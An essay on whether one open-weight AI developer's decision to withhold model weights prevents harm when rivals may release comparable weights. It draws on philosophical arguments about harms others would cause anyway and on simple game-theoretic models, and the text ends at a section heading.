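# Whether one open-weight developer's restraint matters when rivals release comparable weights

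## The argument and the terms it uses

Some developers of artificial intelligence publish their finished models for anyone to download, while others keep theirs on their own computers and sell access. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, became known in AI for its free Llama models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and Moonshot (maker of Kimi) also publish theirs. In 2025 Meta stated in writing for the first time that some models might be too dangerous to publish. A common objection is that such a limit at any single firm achieves nothing if someone else publishes an equally capable model. This objection combines four claims, each of which can be false while the others are true.

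### What publishing the weights means

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service, usually a website or a programming interface. Many people, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, call open-weight models "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, object that the phrase overstates how much the public gets, because developers who publish weights often hold back the training data and the full code.

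With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's own computers, so the developer can screen requests, block answers and suspend accounts. Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that it can also change the safeguards when a new risk appears. The weights include none of these controls. Someone who downloads them gets only the habits that training gave the model, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The downloader can remove those habits by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research on well-meaning users who accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something else. DeepSeek accounted for the loss of its controls in a policy of 3 December 2026. Before publishing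 any model, the company would test it without the safeguards of its own service, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Publication is also permanent. Copies spread to machines that the developer does not control, and the developer cannot recall them if the model later proves to have dangerous abilities. Both supporters and critics of open weights accept this. Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed, says in *Our position on open-weights models* that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, acknowledges that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". A developer who withholds weights by mistake can still publish them later, but publication cannot be undone, so any limit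 has to apply before release.

### Safety frameworks and release thresholds

A safety framework is a published policy that states which risks a developer tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels. Developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. They differ on where to set the levels, how often to test, how much margin to leave between a test result and a limit, and whether the last resort is to pause development or delete the weights.

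Such a framework may include a release threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the developer will not publish weights or will publish them only on conditions. The dispute stems from Meta's threshold. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels of risk, marking the middle level "Do not release" and committing to halt development at the highest. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed the admission that some models may be too dangerous to release in its comment *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), and asked whether a Meta model would still cross the threshold if another model could enable the same attack.

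Meta has since issued a second version under the name Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The question has also become more pressing for the company. In August 2026, after a year of mixing open and closed releases, Meta published a family of small open-weight models and announced plans to also open the weights of its most advanced model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

### The argument in steps

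In the argument against one firm's restraint, "restraint" covers withholding weights, delaying their release, or removing a dangerous capability before publishing them.

1. Rivals will release weights comparable to the ones the firm is considering.
2. Those weights carry the same dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm.
3. People who would misuse the firm's model will use a rival's model instead.
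4. The firm's restraint does not change what rivals do.
5. Therefore the firm's restraint prevents no harm.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Hall, "What's the alternative?" He reasons that once capable models are free to download, holding back American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* is blunter about the limits on open models then under discussion in the United States: "Restrictions do not make those models disappear."

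Both were talking about national restrictions, not one firm's threshold, but the reasoning carries over because a single firm controls less of the supply than a country does. The closest version about one firm is a clause from Anthropic's policy of the time, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer built dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because then "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

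### Where each step can fail

Rivals may decide not to publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance open source against security. Some observers took the matter as settled when China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source in a July 2026 speech, but Webster points out that the same speech also called for security and controllability. In December, DeepSeek published a policy restricting the release of its strongest models, which TechNode also reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so it is poor evidence of what DeepSeek will do, though it does suggest that the company has been weighing limits. Written policies and the record of past releases are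 the main evidence on this step of the argument. The history of export controls also helps, because export-control officials have long had to ask whether a buyer could get the same item from abroad.

Whether rivals' weights are comparable also depends on when they are released. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. A frontier developer that published its weights would therefore give downloaders capabilities months before they could otherwise get them. Meta's recent models have fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so its lead over Chinese open-weight models is probably shorter, and it may have no lead at all.

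Even a rival model released on time may match on general tests but differ in dangerous abilities. A model can be excellent at mathematics and conversation but know rather little virology, perhaps because its developer filtered the training data. Capability tests can settle whether two models differ in this way, as can controlled comparisons of the same model with and without a given ability. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models, so claims that two models are equally dangerous are often untested.

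The argument also assumes that users would switch to a rival's model. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A rival's enormous model can't replace a small one from Meta for someone with a laptop, whatever the benchmarks show. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that the frameworks of companies that release open weights often become industry standards, and gave Llama as its example. Users whose software and know-how are all built around one family of models also have a reason to stay with it. A well-funded attacker would probably put up with the inconvenience of switching, though, so this step of the argument may be strongest for the most dangerous users. Adoption data and records of actual misuse can test it.

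The claim that rivals will carry on regardless is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what they would have done if the firm had chosen otherwise. A threshold at one prominent firm might help other firms justify adopting their own, or a government might use it as the basis for a rule. It might also leave a gap in the market that rivals hurry to fill. Formal models of competition, past reactions to rivals' releases, and the record of agreements between developers all help in assessing the claim.

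Hedlin argues that the United States would "only worsen the safety risks" by abandoning open weights, because China might then distribute more dangerous models everywhere. Opponents of restraint can welcome that advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the five steps above, which treat one firm's weights as interchangeable with another's. If the Chinese substitutes are more dangerous, the weights are not interchangeable, and it matters a good deal who publishes what and in what condition. Hedlin proposes that American developers publish safer open-weight models, including by removing dangerous capabilities, which is itself a form of restraint.

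Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival publishes in time, that the rival's weights would support 90 per cent of the same harm, and that 90 per cent of misusers would switch. If the three are independent, the share of the harm that happens anyway is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 per cent, and restraint prevents the other 27. If the firm's example also lowers the chance that the rival publishes to 80 per cent, restraint prevents about 35 per cent. If the rival instead rushes in and is certain to publish, the figure drops to 19. With no such reaction and all three numbers at 99 per cent, restraint still prevents about 3 per cent. That may be too little to justify giving up the benefits of a release, but a firm that says so is weighing costs, and has stopped claiming that restraint does nothing.

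### Marginal risk and counterfactual impact

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a firm finishes a model in March that can find software flaws no published model can find, and a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in June. The marginal risk of a release in March is high, because nothing else available can find those flaws. The counterfactual impact is smaller, because the release gives attackers the ability only three months earlier than they would have had it anyway. If the firm waits until July, both are close to zero.

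The case against restraint is about counterfactual impact, since it depends on what rivals will do. Developers, however, increasingly speak of marginal risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they do not all measure it against the same baseline. Some compare a new model with human performance, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. A firm that picks its own baseline has a lot of latitude to report a low marginal risk.

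Even an accurate baseline can be misleading if it keeps moving. If the firm and its rival take turns publishing models, each slightly more capable than the other's last one, every release adds little to what people could already do, but the total increase is large after enough rounds. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first, then measuring each addition against it.

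*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the harder question of whether the baseline should include models that competitors have not released yet but probably will. It warns that including them could lead to an industry in which each company "behaves recklessly in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly". Each company's forecast would then be accurate, partly because companies believed the argument and acted on it. This is a reason to reject the argument as a rule for every company to follow. A single company's forecast could still be right, because its competitors may keep acting on the argument even if it recognizes that the reasoning is circular.

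### Three conclusions that people run together

If all the premises hold for a particular model, restraint has no effect in that case. People often go on to say that restraint is not morally required, but that needs a further ethical premise, that nobody has a duty to stay out of a harm that will happen anyway. Many people reject that premise. Restraint might also prevent a little harm and still not be a duty, if it deprived the public of enough of the benefits that the letter published by Microsoft claims for open weights, such as cheaper tools, competition and defensive research.

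The third conclusion, that a safety framework is not worth having, has the weakest support of the three. A firm can know that its model adds nothing to what rivals offer only by testing it and comparing it with theirs, and such testing is a large part of what a framework requires. Özcan and colleagues accept the argument's premise that one company can freely publish a model which another considers too dangerous to open, but they take it as a reason for common standards on release. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that the testing would have to be global to work. Zuckerberg complains that American restrictions benefit foreign labs, but he has not given up on release criteria. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that, in the same August announcements, he said Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the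 safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases meet them.

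## Philosophical arguments about harms others would cause anyway

For about fifty years, philosophers have argued over whether it is all right to do something harmful because somebody else would do it anyway. Their examples involve weapons laboratories, polluting factories and supermarket chickens, but a developer makes the same excuse when it publishes a dangerous model because a rival is about to. Their answers can be compared using the earlier example of the firm that finishes its flaw-finding model in March, with a rival's equally capable one due in June. With either model, some people will break into hospital computers and many more will do useful work. If the firm knows that nothing it does will stop the rival, may it publish in March?

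### George and the more zealous chemist

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster.

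A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, would say George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams rejects both this answer and the reasoning behind it. A utilitarian holds George just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility. This doctrine excludes the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

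Williams uses "integrity" to mean the connection between a person's actions and the convictions they come from. Opposing chemical weapons may be central to George's life. If he has to give that up whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences, then those plans determine how he lives, even when he thinks the people who made them are doing wrong. But Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. He pairs George with Jim, a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious.

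George's situation supports the argument against restraint better than a weights release does. His best reason for taking the job is that the laboratory has only one vacancy, so he would keep the zealot out. A firm that publishes weights in March doesn't stop a rival from publishing in June, after which both sets would be in circulation. A developer who says "better us than someone less careful" therefore needs evidence that its release would draw users away from the more dangerous model.

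A prominent firm also has more influence than George. Williams concludes that George's choice would not set a precedent, because George is not in a public enough position and other chemists have probably made up their minds. He adds that such effects depend on who is acting and how publicly. When a company like Meta publishes or withholds a model, the whole industry hears about it. This is a reason for restraint, but it is a utilitarian reason and does not concern integrity.

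On Williams's view, if the firm has built itself around a promise not to release dangerous models, the rival's plans for June are not by themselves a reason to abandon that promise in March. If the firm has no such commitment, the view offers little guidance. The obvious objection is that a company has no integrity in Williams's sense, since a new chief executive can quickly change what it stands for. One can reply that the people who work there do have convictions, and that some of them may have joined because of the promise. That seems right, but it supports an engineer who refuses to work on the release more strongly than it supports the claim that the firm must not go ahead.

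### Bean thieves and clean hands

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" begins with a scientist much like George and with British arms sales to South Africa. Glover points out that someone else will always be willing to take on a contract killing or run a gas chamber at Belsen, yet hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse for doing so. Still, he thinks the excuse is very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts mainly by their consequences.

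Glover first deals with a related excuse, that one person's act makes too small a difference to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. Each has plainly harmed someone. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts. This time every bowl holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers have again lost their entire lunch. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each person has done a hundredth of the harm.

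This principle applies only where harm is a matter of degree and every act adds some, so it does not always make each of ten developers responsible for a tenth of the damage. Glover contrasts the beans with an election, in which a vote beyond the winning margin changes nothing. Releasing a second model that does exactly what an available one does is like casting a surplus vote. A long run of releases, each a little more capable than the last, is much more like the beans, and the *International AI Safety Report* compares this situation to a boiling frog.

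Many people would answer the weapons scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply fails once the question describes the act fully. The question becomes something like "What if every scientist took such a job when an equally able one would otherwise take it?", and the answer is that nothing changes. Leaving out what others will do makes the question more demanding, but it can also be dangerous. A country that disarmed because every country should might be the only one to do it, and be destroyed. But if each developer publishes only because it expects the others to, the full description has to include the fact that their expectations reinforce each other.

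Glover's own reply to the scientist relies on side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead. A refusal on principle might slightly improve the moral climate among scientists, and he could campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes self-reinforcing influences, which he calls spirals. For example, when people lose faith in a currency, fewer buy it, which weakens faith further. A firm that holds back in March keeps its standing to criticise the rival in June, and it might start a spiral of restraint. It can also use the model privately to find and report flaws, leaving fewer for people to find with the rival's weights. This reduces the harm after June as well as before it.

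Glover admits that side effects can also favor taking the job. A scientist with no influence and a large family to feed may have better reasons to accept it than to refuse. Glover contrasts such a person with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal the public would notice. By that measure, Meta has more reason for restraint than a little-known start-up.

Some people would refuse to take part in a harm whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can at least take no part in lies, even if the lies go on to rule the world. Glover objects that when refusing makes things worse, the person who refuses avoids personal involvement while other people suffer the consequences. He thinks we can admire the character of someone who acts this way without believing the act was right. He also doubts Williams's account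 of integrity. An atheist raised to attend church may sensibly ignore feeling guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning, and Glover thinks a person who overrules a moral reaction after reflection likewise loses nothing essential.

The charge about clean hands is strong against Jim, because nineteen more people die if he refuses, but it is weaker against the firm. If the firm waits until June, some people lose three months' use of a free model, while potential victims of attacks in the spring are better off. The strength of the charge against the firm depends on how much those three months would have been worth.

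### Whether the two releases harm people together

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that much of this debate rests on bad arithmetic. One mistake is to divide a total among the people who produced it. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. Four are already going. A fifth could join them or save ten other people alone elsewhere. If he joins, his share of the hundred lives is twenty, so joining looks better. But the four don't need him, and if he joins them the other ten die. Parfit's rule is to compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't. On this view, an act harms someone, in the sense that matters morally, only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

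That rule seems to excuse too much. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither gunman leaves the victim worse off, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. So Parfit adds that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

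The shooting is a case of overdetermination, in which several acts happen and each is enough to produce the harm. In preemption, one act causes the harm, but a backup would have caused it otherwise. In Parfit's example of preemption, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. Y caused the death, and the poison was the backup. Parfit thinks both act wrongly here too, because together they harm the victim.

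Whether the two releases involve preemption or overdetermination depends on when the attack happens. If an attacker downloads the firm's weights in March and uses them to break into a hospital in July, that is preemption, because the attacker used the firm's weights but would otherwise have used the rival's. An attack in April is neither, because the rival's weights aren't available yet and the attack wouldn't happen without the firm's release. Overdetermination applies only from June onwards, and only to the fact that the public has the capability at all, since either set of weights is then enough to provide it. People who call a release redundant are usually thinking of that later period and overlook the earlier months, when the firm's release does make a difference.

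On Parfit's account, the group that does a harm is the smallest set of people who could together have prevented it by acting differently. Without this limit, he notes, one could add Fred Astaire to any group of murderers. Neither developer could have prevented the July attack alone, but the two could have prevented it together. On this view, both act wrongly in publishing, and the firm can't excuse itself by citing the rival's release.

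The firm may still have an excuse. In another version of the poisoning case, Y can save a second person's life only by doing something that kills the poisoned victim at once and painlessly, and does it because the victim is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks that Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer, because Y would have killed no one if X had behaved differently. By the same reasoning, a firm does not share the blame if it publishes for the sake of a large benefit to others and would have held back if its rival had, but a firm that would have published regardless does. A written policy might be evidence of what a developer would have done if its rivals had been more careful. If the rival's decision also depends on the firm's, the excuse fails, because either of them could have stopped both releases by holding back.

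Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) writes of the supposed error about groups, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". The draft distinguishes what would be right given all the facts from what a person ought to do on the evidence. If the two gunmen happen to fire at the same moment, each has every reason to believe that he is killing someone, and that is enough to condemn him. If they agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. Neither explanation relies on a claim about what they did together.

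In the remaining cases, nobody colluded and each person expects the others to go ahead. Parfit argues that if restraint requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, each person ought to hold back, since doing so can't make things worse and might make them better. If restraint does require a sacrifice, restraint by one person alone may be slightly worse than restraint by nobody, so each has to judge how likely the others are to join in. Withholding a useful model does require a sacrifice. On Parfit's later view, then, the firm should consider how likely the rival is to follow its example when it weighs harm after June. If there is no chance of that, the firm does nothing wrong by adding to that harm through its release.

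*Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the 1984 view for a different reason. The chapter argues that in such cases people's intentions determine whether their actions are permissible. A firm that publishes weights to help hospitals defend themselves might then be acting permissibly, while one that publishes the same weights to ruin a competitor is not, even if the victims are the same. A patient whose operation is cancelled because of an attack has little reason to care about this difference. But the chapter also argues that intentions affect who is liable to punishment or to pay compensation, which might matter to the patient.

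### Counting the expected difference

Shelly Kagan tries to explain what is wrong in these cases without appealing to groups or motives. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. One customer's purchase will most likely change nothing. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher reorders twice, and he would have done so if there had been 66. But a customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is an exact multiple of 25, and in that case staying away would have spared 25 chickens. The expected cost of buying one is

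1/25 × 25 = 1

chicken's worth of suffering. If that is worse than the pleasure of the meal is good, the customer shouldn't buy it, even though the purchase probably makes no difference.

The calculation depends on the buyer not knowing how many other chickens will sell. Kagan imagines a reliable caller telling you that exactly 66 others will sell today. You would then know that buying yours changes nothing, and he accepts that a consequentialist can't condemn the purchase, leaving aside effects such as encouraging other people. Some readers will find this disappointing, but he thinks it follows from caring about results.

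In the case of the two releases, the firm knows that the harm in July would happen anyway, but it doesn't know this about the harm in April. It has to weigh three months of additional attacks against three months of additional benefits, and count any effect of its choice on what happens later. If the benefits are larger, it should publish in March. A real developer would also have to allow for the chance that the rival is late or changes its mind. DeepSeek's short-lived release policy is a reason not to feel certain about a rival's plans.

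Anthropic's former clause about lowering its safeguards rested on similar reasoning. Under Kagan's method, the company would also have to ask whether its decision affects the competitor, which is easy to forget when it looks only at its own contribution.

In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Julia Nefsky, one of Kagan's main critics, describes her subject as what individuals have moral reason to do when outcomes depend on what many people do. Her 2011 reply to Kagan concerns harms that build up gradually. Kagan had imagined a torture machine with a thousand switches, each adding too little current for the victim to feel. He argued that such a machine is impossible because the victim, asked whether he is in pain, would answer "no" with no switches on and "yes" with all of them on, so the answer has to change at some switch. Nefsky doubts that there has to be a sharp point when the harm has vague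 boundaries. If there isn't one, Kagan can't calculate expected harm from the chance of flipping a triggering switch. A consequentialist reply, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), argues that these examples are misdescribed, because either many of the acts do a tiny amount of harm or a few of them do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

This dispute matters less for a single major release than for the slow erosion of standards, where no one announcement seems to make the industry reckless. Nefsky has also argued that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, provided the contribution isn't superfluous. This suggests that the firm's restraint can contribute to a norm while rivals are still deciding whether to adopt limits, even if no one can show that it changed the outcome, but not once a rival is certain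 to publish and nobody else is watching.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Mark Budolfson argues against Kagan, Parfit and others who answer the problem by appealing to expected consequences. The expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken produced only if orders closely follow sales. Real supply chains have waste and spare stock that can absorb a lost sale, so the expected effect of one purchase can be far smaller than the average effect of all purchases. The same reasoning can apply to open weights. If five equally capable models are already free to download, withholding a sixth leaves attackers about as well supplied as before, so attributing a sixth of the harm to the sixth developer would be a mistake.

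Kagan's defenders can accept this and use the smaller number in the calculation. I don't think that fully answers Budolfson's objection, which is that consequentialism will then excuse acts that many people are sure are wrong.

 In the March case, though, there is no slack at all until June.

### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that individuals are accountable for collective harms in which they intentionally participate, whatever difference their own part made. On this view, a soldier in a firing squad is accountable for the death even if the other bullets would have been enough. The book starts from two assumptions that, according to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, we are raised to make. The first is that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and the second is that I am accountable only if I could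 control whether it happened. The problem is that a group can do something terrible even when no member made a difference to it or could control whether it happened.

It is less clear what the firm in March is participating in. It doesn't share the attackers' aims, and it is competing with the rival. Kutz's account requires people to intend to do their part in something they do together, so on a strict reading, publishing the weights is not complicity in the hospital attacks. It might be complicity if the two developers agreed to release their models together despite the danger, or if the firm gave its model to a group in order to help with an attack.

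*Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) starts from Kutz's principle and argues for expanding it. If the principle were expanded so far that knowingly supplying a tool counted as taking part, the firm would be complicit because it knows that some downloaders will attack hospitals, but so would anyone who sells kitchen knives. A defender could limit the principle to severe harms that the supplier can foresee and could reasonably have guarded against. This limit is plausible and resembles a release threshold. But the firm's responsibility would then rest mostly on an ordinary duty to take care, and the argument would no longer need the idea that the firm and the attackers are acting together.

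Arms sales are a closer comparison than firing squads. Politicians sometimes defend selling weapons to an oppressive regime by saying that the sale makes its victims no worse off. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and holds that it often fails to justify the sale. As the title suggests, the objection concerns what a sale expresses as well as what the weapons do. A government that knowingly arms a murderous regime shows the victims that it cares little about them.

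Weights are different because the publisher doesn't choose its customers, and offering a model to everyone doesn't endorse the worst person who downloads it. The comparison fits better if the firm has already classed the model as too dangerous to release, then publishes it because a rival is about to release one. Potential victims could fairly complain that the firm recognised the danger to them but let it justify caution only while caution didn't make the firm fall behind competitors.

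### If the rival publishes on the same day

If a rival releases comparable weights three months after the firm does, the attacks that the firm's weights enable in the meantime happen because it published, and would not have happened anyway. A consequentialist therefore has to count them, and someone who cares about integrity or complicity can't dismiss them as the rival's doing. The firm may still be justified in publishing, but only if the benefits outweigh those attacks.

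Suppose the rival will publish interchangeable weights on the same day, its decision is final, and nobody will imitate the firm. For Kagan, any benefit is enough to justify publishing. In 1984, Parfit would still have condemned a firm that would have published regardless of its rival, but by 1988 he would have looked at the firm's motives. Kutz would ask whether the two developers were acting together, and Williams would ask whether the firm was abandoning something it had stood for.

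By assumption, the hospitals are no safer if the firm holds back, so anyone who thinks it should still do so must be concerned with the firm's own part in the harm. Glover would call that an excessive concern with clean hands. Williams could answer that a company that gives up its commitments whenever a rival is ready to do worse is in effect letting the rival decide its policy.

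## Formal models of restraint among several developers

One firm's restraint keeps nothing from attackers if a rival is certain to publish the same weights on the same day. But firms are rarely certain of this, and most have several rivals. Simple models from economics and game theory can estimate how much one firm's restraint achieves under these conditions, and the estimate depends heavily on how the rivals respond.

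### The most capable release sets what everyone can use

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution. If farmers on a low island each maintain one stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets the largest contribution. If ten laboratories each develop a vaccine, everyone can use the best one, and the other nine add little.

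Protection from dangerous open weights follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose three developers publish models that score 70, 60 and 50 out of 100 on a test of finding software flaws. Attackers can download any of them, so they have a capability of 70. If we measure each developer's restraint by how far below 100 it stays, the three figures are 30, 40 and 50, and the public's protection is 30, the lowest. With cᵢ for the capability that developer i publishes,

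100 − max cᵢ = min (100 − cᵢ).

The left side is a best-shot rule for capability, the right side is a weakest-link rule for restraint, and the two sides are equal. If the developer at 60 withholds its model, protection stays at 30. If the developer at 70 withholds its model, protection rises only to 40, because the model at 60 is still available. One firm's restraint therefore matters only if its model would be the most dangerous one available, and it raises protection only by the gap between that model and the next most dangerous one.

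This assumes that every attacker can run the best model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its Kimi K3. Attackers without that hardware may be limited to smaller models, so the restraint of a developer that makes them can matter more than its rank suggests.

People have less reason to shirk when providing a weakest-link good. A farmer who neglects his stretch of wall floods his own fields too, so he can't leave the work to his neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to shirk least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. But this incentive only helps among developers who want the protection and would hold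 back if they trusted the others to do the same. A developer that gains more from publishing than it loses from other people's attacks has no such reason to hold back.

Participants who are willing to contribute can also end up contributing too little. When the lowest contribution determines what everyone gets, nobody benefits from contributing more than the lowest amount they expect from others, so low expectations tend to sustain themselves. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study this kind of "weakest-link" good when each participant knows only its own costs. They find several stable outcomes, and even the best of them is inefficient.

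### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers also disagree about whether a release would do harm at all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which any member can act alone and all want what is best for everyone. One of its examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

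In the model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has a chance p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent mistakenly acts about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. Although nobody in the model is selfish or biased, the group acts too often because the agent who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

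A lone agent can correct for this by asking what the others' inaction implies. If its choice makes the difference, all the others must have considered the same question and held back, which is evidence that its own estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious this should make each agent in a model where the average action is neutral and the errors are as large as the real differences in value. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. Agents who can communicate could pool what they know or hold a vote.

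This complicates the case against restraint. A firm's restraint is decisive when it wants to publish and all its rivals are holding back, but that is also when it has the most reason to doubt its own judgement. If a rival has already published an equivalent model, most of that reason disappears, provided the firm's model adds nothing to the rival's.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support a general rule of deferring to the group, since mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes the same point its main objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone was useful. AI developers don't seem that deferential, and many have commercial reasons to publish. But a company that sells access to a closed model has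 a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of open ones. The formal model used by Bostrom and colleagues leaves out both motives.

### The chance that anyone releases

Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i publishes weights with some dangerous capability in the coming year, and suppose for now that the developers decide independently. The chance that nobody publishes is the product of (1 − p) over all of them. If developer i commits to withholding, its own factor becomes 1, so the chance that somebody publishes falls by

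pᵢ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

with one factor in brackets for each rival. In words, this is the chance that the firm would have published multiplied by the chance that none of its rivals would.

If five developers each independently have a 0.1 chance of releasing comparable weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If one of them commits to withholding, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. But if one rival is certain to publish, the commitment changes nothing, however careful the other three rivals are, because a release will happen anyway. If that rival's chance of publishing is 0.9 instead, the commitment lowers the overall chance of a release by less than one percentage point.

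The seven-point reduction is for a policy that a firm adopts before it knows whether it will ever have such a model or want to publish it. A firm that already has finished weights is choosing between publishing for certain and not publishing, so its own p is 1. By withholding them, it cuts the chance that the public gets the capability that year from 100 per cent to 34 per cent. People who dismiss a release threshold as negligible may have the smaller reduction in mind, but the firm will apply the threshold when the larger one holds.

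The formula also implies that one firm's restraint lowers the total more when others are restrained. If all five developers halve their chances to 0.05, the total falls from 41 per cent to 23, a larger drop than one firm achieves by ruling out release altogether. *Who's Driving?* (2025) studies competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It describes a similar network effect, in which shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part.

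The assumption that rivals decide independently is a strong one. Suppose all four rivals follow one government, which has a 10 per cent chance of letting them all publish and otherwise stops them all. Each rival is as likely to publish as before, but the chance that none does rises from 66 to 90 per cent. A firm with finished weights therefore achieves more by withholding them. Counting rivals can mislead because four companies under one regulator may behave more like one company.

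### How long restraint lasts and what the time is worth

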